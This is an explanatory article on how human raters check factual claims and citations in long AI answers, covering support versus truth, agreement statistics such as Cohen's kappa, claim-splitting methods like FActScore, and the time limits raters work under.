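# Human verification of factual claims and citations in long AI answers

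## What a rater is asked to verify

AI chatbots and search engines answer many questions with several sentences or paragraphs of factual statements, often with citations. Companies and researchers pay people, known as raters or annotators, to check these answers. Raters read an answer, open the sources it cites, sometimes search the web for other evidence, and record a verdict such as "accurate" or "not supported". Developers use the verdicts to measure how often a model is wrong and to train later models. However, "check the facts" can mean at least four different jobs, and an answer that passes one check can fail another.

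### Four questions about one answer

Suppose a parent asks an AI system whether honey is a good remedy for a child's cough, and the system replies with three sentences, each with one citation.

| Sentence in the answer | What it cites | Is the claim true? | Does the source exist? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey can ease a child's cough at night. | A beekeepers' web page on how bees make honey | Yes | Yes | No |
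| A tablespoon of honey has about 20 calories. | A recipe site that gives the same figure | No, it has over 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Antibiotics do not cure a cough that comes from a cold. | A medical journal article that nobody ever wrote | Yes | No | No |

The first sentence is true, but its citation is unsupportive because the beekeepers' page, though real and about honey, contains nothing about coughs. A rater who already believes the claim may not notice this. The second sentence cites its source faithfully, but the claim is false because the recipe site has the number wrong. The third sentence makes a true claim but cites a fabricated reference, a work that does not exist.

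The fourth question is whether anything important is missing. This answer omits the warning that babies under twelve months should not eat honey, which can give them botulism. A rater could correct all three sentences and replace every bad citation, yet still pass an answer that might harm an infant.

All of this work involves a distinction between factuality and support. A claim is factual if it is true on the best available evidence, and it is supported if a given source states or entails it, whether or not it is true. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked raters about support. The raters examined answers from four AI search engines of early 2023 and judged whether "according to the citation" could correctly go before each sentence. The calorie sentence passes that test and the cough sentence fails it. Liu and colleagues say their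 measure is meant to let readers trace a statement to its source and decide for themselves whether to trust it, not to assess factuality.

Their form let raters choose full support, partial support or no support. It also had options for a source that both supports and refutes the statement, a statement too unclear to judge, and an article the rater could not open. The last option covered both paywalls and dead links, so a fabricated web address would go into the same category as a real article behind a paywall, and the data would not show whether the source existed.

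Whether a source supports a claim is a narrower question than whether the claim is true. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that checking only citations misses claims that have none, and treats support from one text as if it were scientific consensus. The text may be out of date or disputed, or the AI system may have picked it because it agreed with the claim.

Studies of factuality use different labels, which can mislead. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), raters marked claims from AI answers as "Supported", "Refuted" or "NotEnoughInfo". "Supported" meant that evidence from a list of vetted websites confirmed the claim was true as of a stated date, whether or not the answer's own citations supported it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, raters could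 call a sentence "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported" or "Disputed", but the analysis counted the last three together as inaccurate. This makes scoring easier but hides a distinction that matters to readers, between sentences for which a rater found no evidence and sentences that the evidence contradicts.

Raters need a separate procedure to check for omissions. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), three medical doctors compared AI-written conclusions about medical questions with systematic reviews, which pool the research on one question. To judge correctness, they looked in the review for each fact the AI text contained. To judge coverage, they took each fact in the review's conclusions and checked whether the AI text included it. The coverage task is possible only because someone has already listed the facts a good answer needs. The rater has no such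 list for the parent's question about honey and has to think of the botulism warning unprompted.

### Who the raters are

Many raters are crowd workers, whom researchers hire through online platforms for short tasks. Liu and colleagues used 34 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had first read a guidelines document, judged five sample answers and received personal feedback. They earned one dollar for each answer with citations and spent about four minutes on it. Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people through a similar platform, Prolific, from a pool filtered for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

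Other projects hire contractors who do this work professionally. Niwa and colleagues outsourced theirs to a Japanese firm, where three people each judged 1,913 claims. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or $2.50 per person's verdict. Liu and colleagues paid one dollar for a whole answer. The different workforce surely explains part of the gap, but the task was also harder. The firm's raters had to look for evidence in up to ten candidate web pages, while the Mechanical Turk workers only had to read the pages that the answer cited.

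Specialists, such as the three doctors, are the scarcest group. Huang and colleagues recruited people with PhD-level expertise to check long AI-written research reports, and asked each to propose questions from a field in which they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. But if only a handful of people can judge a claim, researchers will rarely find a second or third to check the first one's verdict.

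### Where the verdicts go

Raters' verdicts are most visibly used in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items on which researchers compare models. Researchers can compute a score directly from the verdicts, as Liu and colleagues did when they counted how many citations supported their claims. They can also use the verdicts as an answer key. Niwa and colleagues had six language models judge the same claims and scored each model by how well it matched the human labels. Benchmarks of this kind usually use atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information.

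A second use is training. In a preference comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. In the standard formulation, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

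Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's score rises above the other. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to match the choices people made. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A later method, direct preference optimization, omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

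The raters' judgments are the only information either method has about what is true. If raters prefer a confident answer that contains a false claim, that answer gets a higher score. Jain and colleagues warn that such unreliable feedback can reward answers that merely look good.

Human verdicts also help researchers decide whether an automated factuality grader can replace human raters. The grader is a language model, usually with web search, that extracts the claims from an answer and judges them. It is much cheaper than a person, but before relying on one, researchers normally have people label a sample of the same items and compare the two sets of verdicts.

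### Gold labels and majority votes

All these comparisons need a verdict that counts as correct, which researchers call the gold label. Accuracy is the share of a rater's or a model's verdicts that match the gold labels. Gold labels are less certain than the name suggests, because they usually come from human raters too and can contain label noise (errors in the recorded verdicts).

Jain and colleagues had three raters from a pool specially trained in fact-checking judge each of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini, and used the majority verdict as the gold label. The researchers reviewed some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate, though they give no error rate. Individual Prolific workers matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. The workers' most common verdict on each sentence, drawn from about 5.5 ratings on average, matched it 80.6% of the time.

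Majority voting helps because raters often make different mistakes, but it raised accuracy by only five and a half points. If every rater had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, and their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some sentences mislead most raters, so the majority gets them wrong too.

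When merging raters' verdicts, Niwa and colleagues let "Supported" or "Refuted" override "NotEnoughInfo", even when two out of three raters chose the latter, because the third has produced a passage of evidence and the other two have only failed to find one. They used majority vote where "Supported" and "Refuted" conflicted. This override makes sense for a search task, where one person may find what others miss, but it also means that one rater who misreads a passage can determine the gold label alone.

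### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

When no gold label exists, researchers often report inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same verdict. The plain percentage can overstate how reliable the raters are, because two people who mark nearly everything "supported" will agree most of the time even if neither checks the claims.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a statistical guide for medical researchers, give the formula as

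κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of items on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. To work out p_e, Cohen's version imagines that each rater tosses a weighted coin that comes up "supported" exactly as often as that rater really uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

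Take two raters who judge the same 100 claims. Each marks 90 of them "supported", and they agree on 90.

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: supported | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: unsupported | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two raters each mark 90% of claims "supported" and agree with each other on 90% of claims. By chance, both would say "supported" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the claims and "unsupported" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This means the raters' agreement is less than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement, even though a 90% rate looks excellent.

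Statisticians disagree about how much to read into such a result. High agreement with low kappa is common enough to be called the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends looking at each category separately when it might arise. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* raises a more basic objection to how kappa corrects for chance. Two competent raters may both say "supported" 90% of the time because 90% of the claims really are supported, yet kappa attributes the agreement expected from those rates to chance. The correction also treats raters as if they guessed at random, which real raters don't do.

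For fact-checking, though, the low figure in the example points to a real weakness. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a measure called specific agreement, which is calculated separately for each verdict. The two raters reach 94% on "supported" but only 50% on "unsupported", which means that when one of them flags a claim, the other flags it half the time. A developer would most want to know the second figure, because raters are hired to flag bad claims.

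Published studies do not always give enough detail to calculate kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Liu and colleagues had three raters judge each of 250 answers and found that pairs of raters agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supports its statement, but they do not report kappa. If the verdict were a simple yes or no, 82.0% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.64 if raters said yes to half of the citations, and 0.52 if they said yes to three-quarters.

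Kappa is also used to check automated graders. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a study of errors in peer reviews of scientific papers, used the language model GPT-5.5 to classify errors in review comments as errors of fact or of judgment, based on experts' explanations of what was wrong. Two of the researchers classified 178 comments themselves without seeing the model's labels or each other's. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70 and with the model at 0.76 and 0.77, so the researchers kept the model's labels. This agreement is a fair reason to treat the model as a stand-in for a second human reader. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because all three worked from the same explanations and a misleading one could have misled them all.

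Raters can agree and still be wrong, and agreement statistics can't detect this. Two people who check the calorie claim by opening the recipe site will both find the figure of 20 and mark the sentence accurate. Niwa and colleagues tested their labels by having two more people judge 50 of the claims again, and all three sets of factuality labels matched on 94% of them. But the two additional raters were given the passage used for the original verdict, so they could catch a misreading of it but not the failure to consult a better source.

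Researchers can avoid this problem by planting claims they already know to be correct or incorrect. Huang and colleagues hid such claims among the ordinary ones their specialists were checking, and made four out of five of them by altering a genuine sentence to introduce an error. The specialists, working without AI assistance on reports in their own fields, judged 60.8% of the planted claims correctly.

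## Splitting a long answer into separate claims

Each sentence of the honey answer made one claim, so a rater could give each sentence one verdict. Real answers put more claims in each sentence. In the ChatGPT biographies that people checked for *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

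A single verdict on a sentence with several claims loses information. Under a strict rule, a sentence with one wrong date scores the same as a sentence in which everything is wrong. A "partial support" option, like the one on Liu and colleagues' form, leaves each rater to decide how much support counts as partial, and Min and colleagues warn that this can lower agreement between raters. Min and colleagues instead split each answer into atomic claims and had raters judge each one separately.

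### One sentence, step by step

Suppose the AI system follows its opening sentence about honey and coughs with "It is a wonderful remedy that has about 60 calories per tablespoon and is safe from the age of six months." A rater would work through it as follows.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut the answer into sentences | The sentence above, with the question and the neighbouring sentences kept at hand |
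| Split the sentence into atomic claims | "It is a wonderful remedy." "It has about 60 calories per tablespoon." "It is safe from the age of six months." |
| Rewrite each claim to stand alone | "Honey is a wonderful remedy for a child's cough." "Honey has about 60 calories per tablespoon." "Honey is safe for babies from the age of six months." |
| Drop what nobody can check | "Wonderful remedy" goes, because it is an opinion |
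| Label the rest | The calorie claim is supported. The age claim is refuted, because of the risk of botulism |

One of the two remaining claims is supported and the other is wrong, and a reader can tell which from the record. Researchers call the rewriting step decontextualisation. The rewritten claim must keep its original meaning when someone reads it without the surrounding text.

The order of the steps varies. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft system in which a language model removes uncheckable material before splitting the rest into claims. Uncheckable material includes opinions, advice, speculation, very general statements and, usually, sentences that only introduce a list. If a sentence mentions a neutron star's "mind blowing" speeds of up to 600 rotations per second, the model deletes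 "mind blowing" and keeps the number.

Claimify also has a step for ambiguous sentences. For example, the sentence "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company ..." could mean that both companies made both advances or that each made one. The model may choose a reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This prevents the system from checking a claim that isn't in the answer, but users still see the discarded sentence unchecked.

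Researchers use "check-worthiness" to mean whether a claim is worth checking, as distinct from whether it can be checked. They commonly judge it by public interest and potential harm. Metropolitansky and Larson leave it out of their method because they consider it subjective. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a rater with ten minutes and forty claims has to choose which to check, and should check the age at which honey is safe before its calorie count.

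### FActScore's formula and assumptions

Min and colleagues turned the procedure into a score called FActScore. For an answer y, let A be the list of its atomic claims, |A| the number of claims in the list, and C the knowledge source that raters check against. Then

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C],

where the sum runs over every claim a in A, and 1[…] equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The result is the share of claims that the source supports. A system's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines do not count, so a system can raise its score by declining difficult questions. It can also do so by writing less, because the formula ignores recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes.

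The formula rests on three assumptions:

- whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate;
- every claim matters equally;
- the knowledge source does not contradict itself.

Min and colleagues chose biographies as the test material and Wikipedia as the source because this combination comes reasonably close to meeting all three.

FActScore asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, ranging from very famous to obscure. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web. InstructGPT then split each biography into atomic facts, and freelancers corrected the list. A separate group with fact-checking experience used English Wikipedia to label each fact "Supported", "Not-supported" or "Irrelevant". The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, and the work cost about $4 per biography.

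| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Prompts declined | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Agreement between two raters | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

The agreement figures come from the tenth of the data that two people labelled. The scores are for systems from early 2023, so readers can infer little from them about current ones, but the method is still influential.

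The "Irrelevant" label can lower scores substantially. A sentence in one biography listed three television programmes in which the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared, and splitting it produced eight facts. Raters marked four as supported and two of the appearances as unsupported. They marked the last two, which only identified those two programmes as TV shows, as irrelevant. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so this sentence scores 4/8 rather than 4/6. PerplexityAI's biographies often contained irrelevant material copied from search results. Without those facts, its score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%.

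Min and colleagues also examined why raters disagreed. About 70% of the disagreements concerned debatable facts, such as one biography's description of the actor Chadwick Boseman as a producer. He produced one music video but is not known as a producer. Another 21% were plain mistakes. The assumption that support is undebatable fails even for some biographies, so it probably fails more often in politics or medicine.

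### Claims that lose their context

A claim can change meaning when a rater checks it without the surrounding paragraph. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A rater who searches for this claim may find that Smith opposes health care regulation and wrongly mark the claim false. The claim looks complete, so the missing context becomes apparent only after the search. By contrast, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount in Bush's election looks incomplete, but a rater can still check it because only one court fits.

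They therefore test whether a claim has enough context by checking whether adding more changes the verdict. A language model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence on both versions, and judges each. Across four splitting methods and two search set-ups, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. For another 7% to 10%, both versions were judged supported, but the evidence for the shorter version did not support the fuller one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" was taken from a sentence about Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller and immigration policy, but it could be judged supported by evidence about a Miller who designs buildings. These figures measure how often missing context affects automated grading, and people who remember the original paragraph may do better.

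Shared names often cause errors in checking. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) tested an automated checker on 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a page about the right person. The checker was correct on 68.7% of bare atomic claims and on 73.4% to 76.2% of claims with added context, depending on how the context was added. On claims that people had labelled unsupported, added context raised accuracy from 22.4% to 38.8% at best.

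Adding too much context to a claim can reduce the number of documents that fully support it. A claim about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, needs the words "Swedish footballer" to distinguish her from others with that name. If the rewritten claim also gives her birth date and club, a page must also include those details to fully support it. Gunjal and Durrett propose choosing, from the versions that make the claim unambiguous, the one that the most documents fully support. They call this version a molecular fact.

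Researchers tested how often adding context to a claim could stop an article from supporting it. They had a language model write articles that supported the original claim but left out one detail from elsewhere in the answer. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about a "compilation album", so an article that gave the year but not the type of album no longer supported it. A loosely worded instruction to add context caused this problem for 9.6% of claims, and a stricter one for 1.7%. Raters also have to decide how much context to add when they replace "she" or "the album" with a fuller description.

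### Missing, invented and trivial claims

A splitter can also leave claims out or add ones that aren't in the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same language model for all four. DnD splits a sentence and adds context in a single step. SAFE extends FActScore's instructions and adds context separately. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it.

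| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable information captured | Uncheckable information kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer. If a rater finds such a claim false, the answer loses marks for the splitter's mistake. VeriScore rarely added claims that did not follow from the answer, but it missed 44% of the checkable information, so raters would not see any errors in that part. The comparison favours Claimify, but the same two researchers designed both Claimify and the test. A language model also identified the information in each sentence, though the researchers reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of its judgments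 about what the claims captured.

Trivial claims also distort the score, though less obviously. Song and colleagues' raters complained that SAFE produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split a statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. For example, an answer with five claims, two of them false, scores 60%. If the splitter adds three trivial truths, such as "honey is a food", the score rises to 75% although the answer contains the same errors.

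Raters notice this kind of clutter. Song and colleagues showed three people pairs of claim lists and asked them to choose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. Only 26 of 360 choices favoured SAFE over VeriScore, and all three raters agreed on 99 of the 120 pairs. Yet in the comparison on Copilot answers, SAFE captured far more of the checkable information. The two studies used different texts and models, so they do not directly contradict each other. The shorter lists may also have had an advantage with raters, who could see silly claims on the page but not missing ones.

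### How small a claim should be

No rule determines when a rater should stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and then "California exists". Gunjal and Durrett cite earlier work by Wanner and colleagues in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. The denominator of FActScore therefore depends partly on who or what does the splitting. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adds that a fixed splitting rule may work poorly when some passages contain many more facts than others.

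Errors are easier to miss when a claim with several parts is checked as a whole. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a language model can approve a three-part claim because the evidence strongly supports two parts, even though it contradicts the third. Judging each part separately prevents this if the verdicts are combined strictly. The whole claim is refuted if any part is refuted, undecided if no part is refuted but at least one lacks evidence, and supported only if every part is supported. A majority vote would repeat the error, because the two supported parts would outvote the contradicted one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same failure in its own system, where statements with several parts were left unsplit and accepted on partial evidence.

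Experiments with language models do not consistently show that smaller claims lead to better verdicts. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into its two to four atomic facts barely changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on specialised checkers. It also required two to four times as many checks, so the researchers advised against it unless it clearly improved accuracy. Metropolitansky and Larson cite this result and *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu et al., 2024) as evidence that finer claims do not consistently improve fact-checking.

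Results on splitting can conflict even for one type of claim. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of real-world claims about numbers, reports that splitting raised macro-F1 by 31.6%. This score combines precision and recall and gives each verdict category equal weight. The paper also describes wrong verdicts on claims that the system had split too finely or not enough. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) studied numerical claims too, but found that breaking them into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse. Some questions concerned side issues and caused errors in the model's reasoning. The model also already generated several lines of reasoning about each claim, which covered different aspects of it without splitting.

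*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. On one dataset, splitting raised the F1 score by 0.06 when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence, but the gain was negligible when they all came with the same evidence, collected for the original claim. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered the score by 0.07. If the same holds for people, raters who split a sentence should look for evidence on each claim separately, because they gain little from splitting if they judge every claim against the same page. None of these experiments tested that on human raters.

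### True claims that make a false paragraph

Even a perfect split can miss an error in how the claims fit together. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a language model, Llama-13b-chat, for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model merged two men of that name, combining a swimmer's year of birth (1936) with the year of death of a man in American football (1970). Wikipedia supports every claim when each is checked separately, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100% even though the person it describes never existed.

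Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims before anyone checks them. Two claims belong to the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think they concern the same person. The rater finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. If A_i is the i-th group and C_i is its page, the score is

D(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ_i Σ_{a in A_i} 1[a is supported by C_i].

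In Hanley's case, all the claims form one group. The year of death is wrong if the rater links that group to the swimmer, and the year of birth is wrong if the rater links it to the other man.

Chiang and Lee hired three freelancers to score 300 paragraphs about people with shared names, 100 from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
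| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The change reverses the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama tended to copy sentences accurately from the pages it retrieved, which gave it a high FActScore, but it combined facts about different people more often than Tulu did. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the gap should be smaller for ordinary questions. Labeling was also less consistent, with two raters agreeing on 74% to 85% of claim labels, compared with 88% to 96% in Min and colleagues' study.

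D-FActScore corrects mistakes about identity but not other false connections. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Splitting it yields two true claims and loses the false "because". Song and colleagues similarly point out that a sentence about how Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for later ones cannot be split into atomic claims without losing essential context. A rater can guard against both problems by listing the connection as a separate claim and rereading the full paragraph after labelling the parts.

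### People and models as splitters

Most of this evidence concerns splitting by language models, and much less is known about how people split answers. The freelancers in Min and colleagues' study started from a model's draft, dividing its facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, which suggests that the model split more finely than people wanted. The researchers still considered the model's lists close enough to the human ones to use them uncorrected in an automated version of FActScore.

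*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) later compared lists of facts from four freely available models with the human-corrected lists. On a scale of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect match, Gemma scored 0.87, Olmo 0.86, Llama 3.1 0.81 and Qwen 0.62. Each score was the average similarity between the model's facts and the closest human-corrected ones, so a model was not penalized for leaving a fact out.

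Lage and Ostermann then used Olmo to split biographies and Gemma to check the claims. Their scores for ten systems correlated at over 0.99 with those of the two original automated versions, but were much lower. ChatGPT received 46.5%, compared with 71.6% and 60.4% in the original versions. FActScores from different set-ups are therefore not comparable, even when they rank systems almost identically. Because Lage and Ostermann changed both the splitter and the checker, it is unclear which caused the drop.

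Developers sometimes review a model's splits by hand. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions, researchers reviewed 120 passages and found faulty splits in 11. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a pronoun or similar reference unresolved, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting them changed the scores of those 11 passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. The sample is small and the researchers were checking their own system, but the results suggest that a recent model can split specialist text without distorting the overall score much.

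None of these studies had two people split the same answer independently, so they do not show how much raters would differ without a draft. Starting from a draft may hide some of the variation, because people correcting a list may accept divisions they would not have made themselves.

The closest evidence comes from a simpler task, deciding whether a sentence contains a checkable claim. Metropolitansky and Larson report that three people familiar with language technology, one of them an author, did this for 6,490 sentences. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.44 in the first practice round. It rose to 0.54 in the second, after the three had discussed their disagreements, and to 0.72 in the main round. For the 82% of main-round sentences where both raters felt confident, it was 0.86. Reaching this level of agreement took practice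 and discussion, so crowd workers who split answers alone after reading guidelines may well agree less.

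## Whether raters and readers look for evidence

After an answer is split into claims, a rater still has to look for evidence on each one. The recorded verdict does not show whether the rater did so, because a rater who searched for ten minutes and one who guessed can both mark a claim "supported". Better indicators are how much time raters get, what their instructions require, and what people do with citations when checking is optional.

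### Seconds per claim

Min and colleagues spent $4 on each biography, which buys roughly 10 to 16 minutes of a freelancer's time at $15 to $25 an hour. A ChatGPT biography contains about 35 atomic facts, so that leaves 17 to 28 seconds per fact. These times are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the whole payment went to checking.

Half a minute may be enough for that task, because all the facts concern one person and a rater can confirm several on a single Wikipedia page. It is much too short for a separate web search on every claim. Niwa and colleagues report that their three raters spent 294 hours on 5,856 verdicts, or about three minutes per verdict, even though the raters received the candidate web pages. At that pace, checking a biography with 35 facts would take an hour and three-quarters.

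### Deadlines and instructions

Some raters who work for AI companies describe even tighter limits. One rater of Google's Gemini told the Guardian that, six months into the job, her time for each task was cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words, according to the newspaper's report, which Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. If her responses averaged 20 words per sentence and had as many facts per sentence as ChatGPT's biographies, each contained about 110 facts. She would then have had about eight seconds to check each fact, even if she spent the full 15 minutes on checking.

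Low hourly pay alone does not explain this. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that the contractor GlobalLogic paid the raters it hired in the United States for Google $16 to $21 an hour, close to what Min and colleagues paid. An hourly worker loses no money by searching, but can run out of time. Crowd workers who are paid a fixed sum per answer, like Liu and colleagues' raters, earn less per hour the longer they spend checking.

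In its guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, Google told raters to grade some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg, reports that workers sometimes had as little as three minutes. By contrast, Jain and colleagues told their raters to research each sentence online. They let raters choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip a question, but asked them to avoid both.

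Rules about skipping matter because a rater who can neither judge a claim nor skip it has to guess. Android Authority reported that Google used to tell Gemini raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics. Google later told them to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. One contractor objected that this could reduce accuracy by keeping prompts from people who knew more. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. It told the Guardian much the same in 2025 and said the ratings help it measure how well its systems work, but guesses would make that measurement unreliable too.

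These accounts come from a small number of workers and from internal documents that reporters saw, and none includes a count of how often raters searched. It is also unclear how often raters paste an answer into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Browsing logs could show both. For *GISA* (2026), a benchmark of search questions, researchers built a browser extension that recorded people's Google queries, the results they saw, their clicks and the time of each action. They banned language models and told people to ignore Google's AI summaries, so that the logs would capture people's own searching. However, these people were answering questions, not rating AI answers.

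Raters who don't look for evidence have to rely on other cues, such as how confident an answer sounds. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites a finding by Hosking and colleagues that an answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived in it. The paper also suggests that time limits and fatigue could explain why human raters did worse than an AI system with search on long factual answers, but the researchers did not test this.

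### Hard claims on Community Notes

Volunteers have no employer or deadline, so their behaviour might better show how willing people are to look for evidence. In Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, users can propose a note that corrects a misleading post, and other users rate whether the note is helpful. The note becomes public only if people with different political views rate it as helpful.

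*The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) studied 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed such a note between January 2024 and June 2025. The researchers showed the posts, without the notes, to 382 survey participants, who rated from 1 to 5 how difficult each claim would be to fact-check. Of the posts rated easiest, 9.3% received a public note, compared with 5.0% of those rated hardest. Difficulty still predicted whether a post received a public note after the researchers accounted for likes, reposts and follower count.

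Hard-to-check claims received fewer public notes because fewer people rated the notes proposed for them. Users proposed as many notes for hard claims as for easy ones, but each additional point of difficulty was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings on a post's most helpful note. Unhelpful ratings did not increase, so people were staying away rather than disagreeing. Posts with claims that participants found both plausible and hard to check were the least likely to receive a public note. Only 4.6% did, compared with 10.5% of posts with easily checked claims.

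Wack and colleagues found that hard claims attract fewer ratings, which they interpret as unwillingness to make a mental effort. Lack of skill or lack of time would produce the same pattern, and their data cannot show which explanation is right. X records only submitted ratings, so a volunteer who researched a claim for ten minutes and remained unsure looks the same in the data as one who scrolled past.

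The notes may also partly explain why hard claims received fewer ratings. Notes on hard claims cited fewer sources, and people more often marked them as missing key points. Wack and colleagues consider this a minor factor, because notes had less than one fewer link per point of difficulty, while the hardest claims received nearly 25 fewer ratings than the easiest. They also used language models with web search to test whether raters were sensibly holding back from claims that were true. The models did not find hard claims significantly more likely to be true.

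The measure of difficulty is also weak. Two participants who judged the same post barely agreed, with an intraclass correlation of 0.075, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually makes a relationship look weaker rather than creating a false one, so the real effect may be larger. But the participants were not the people who rate notes, and the two groups may differ on which claims are difficult.

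The result does not transfer directly to paid raters, because volunteers can avoid hard claims and leave them unrated. A paid rater who cannot skip a hard claim has to enter a verdict even if it is a guess, and the data will not distinguish that guess from other labels.

### How often readers open a source

Ordinary readers rarely open the sources an AI system cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025, which included 12,593 Google searches that produced an AI summary. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages and in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

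The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers recorded only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries a few weeks after the original searches. The summaries also don't explain the whole difference between 8% and 15%, since longer searches and questions were more likely to produce a summary. Nobody had asked these people to verify anything, and many probably wanted a quick answer to an unimportant question.

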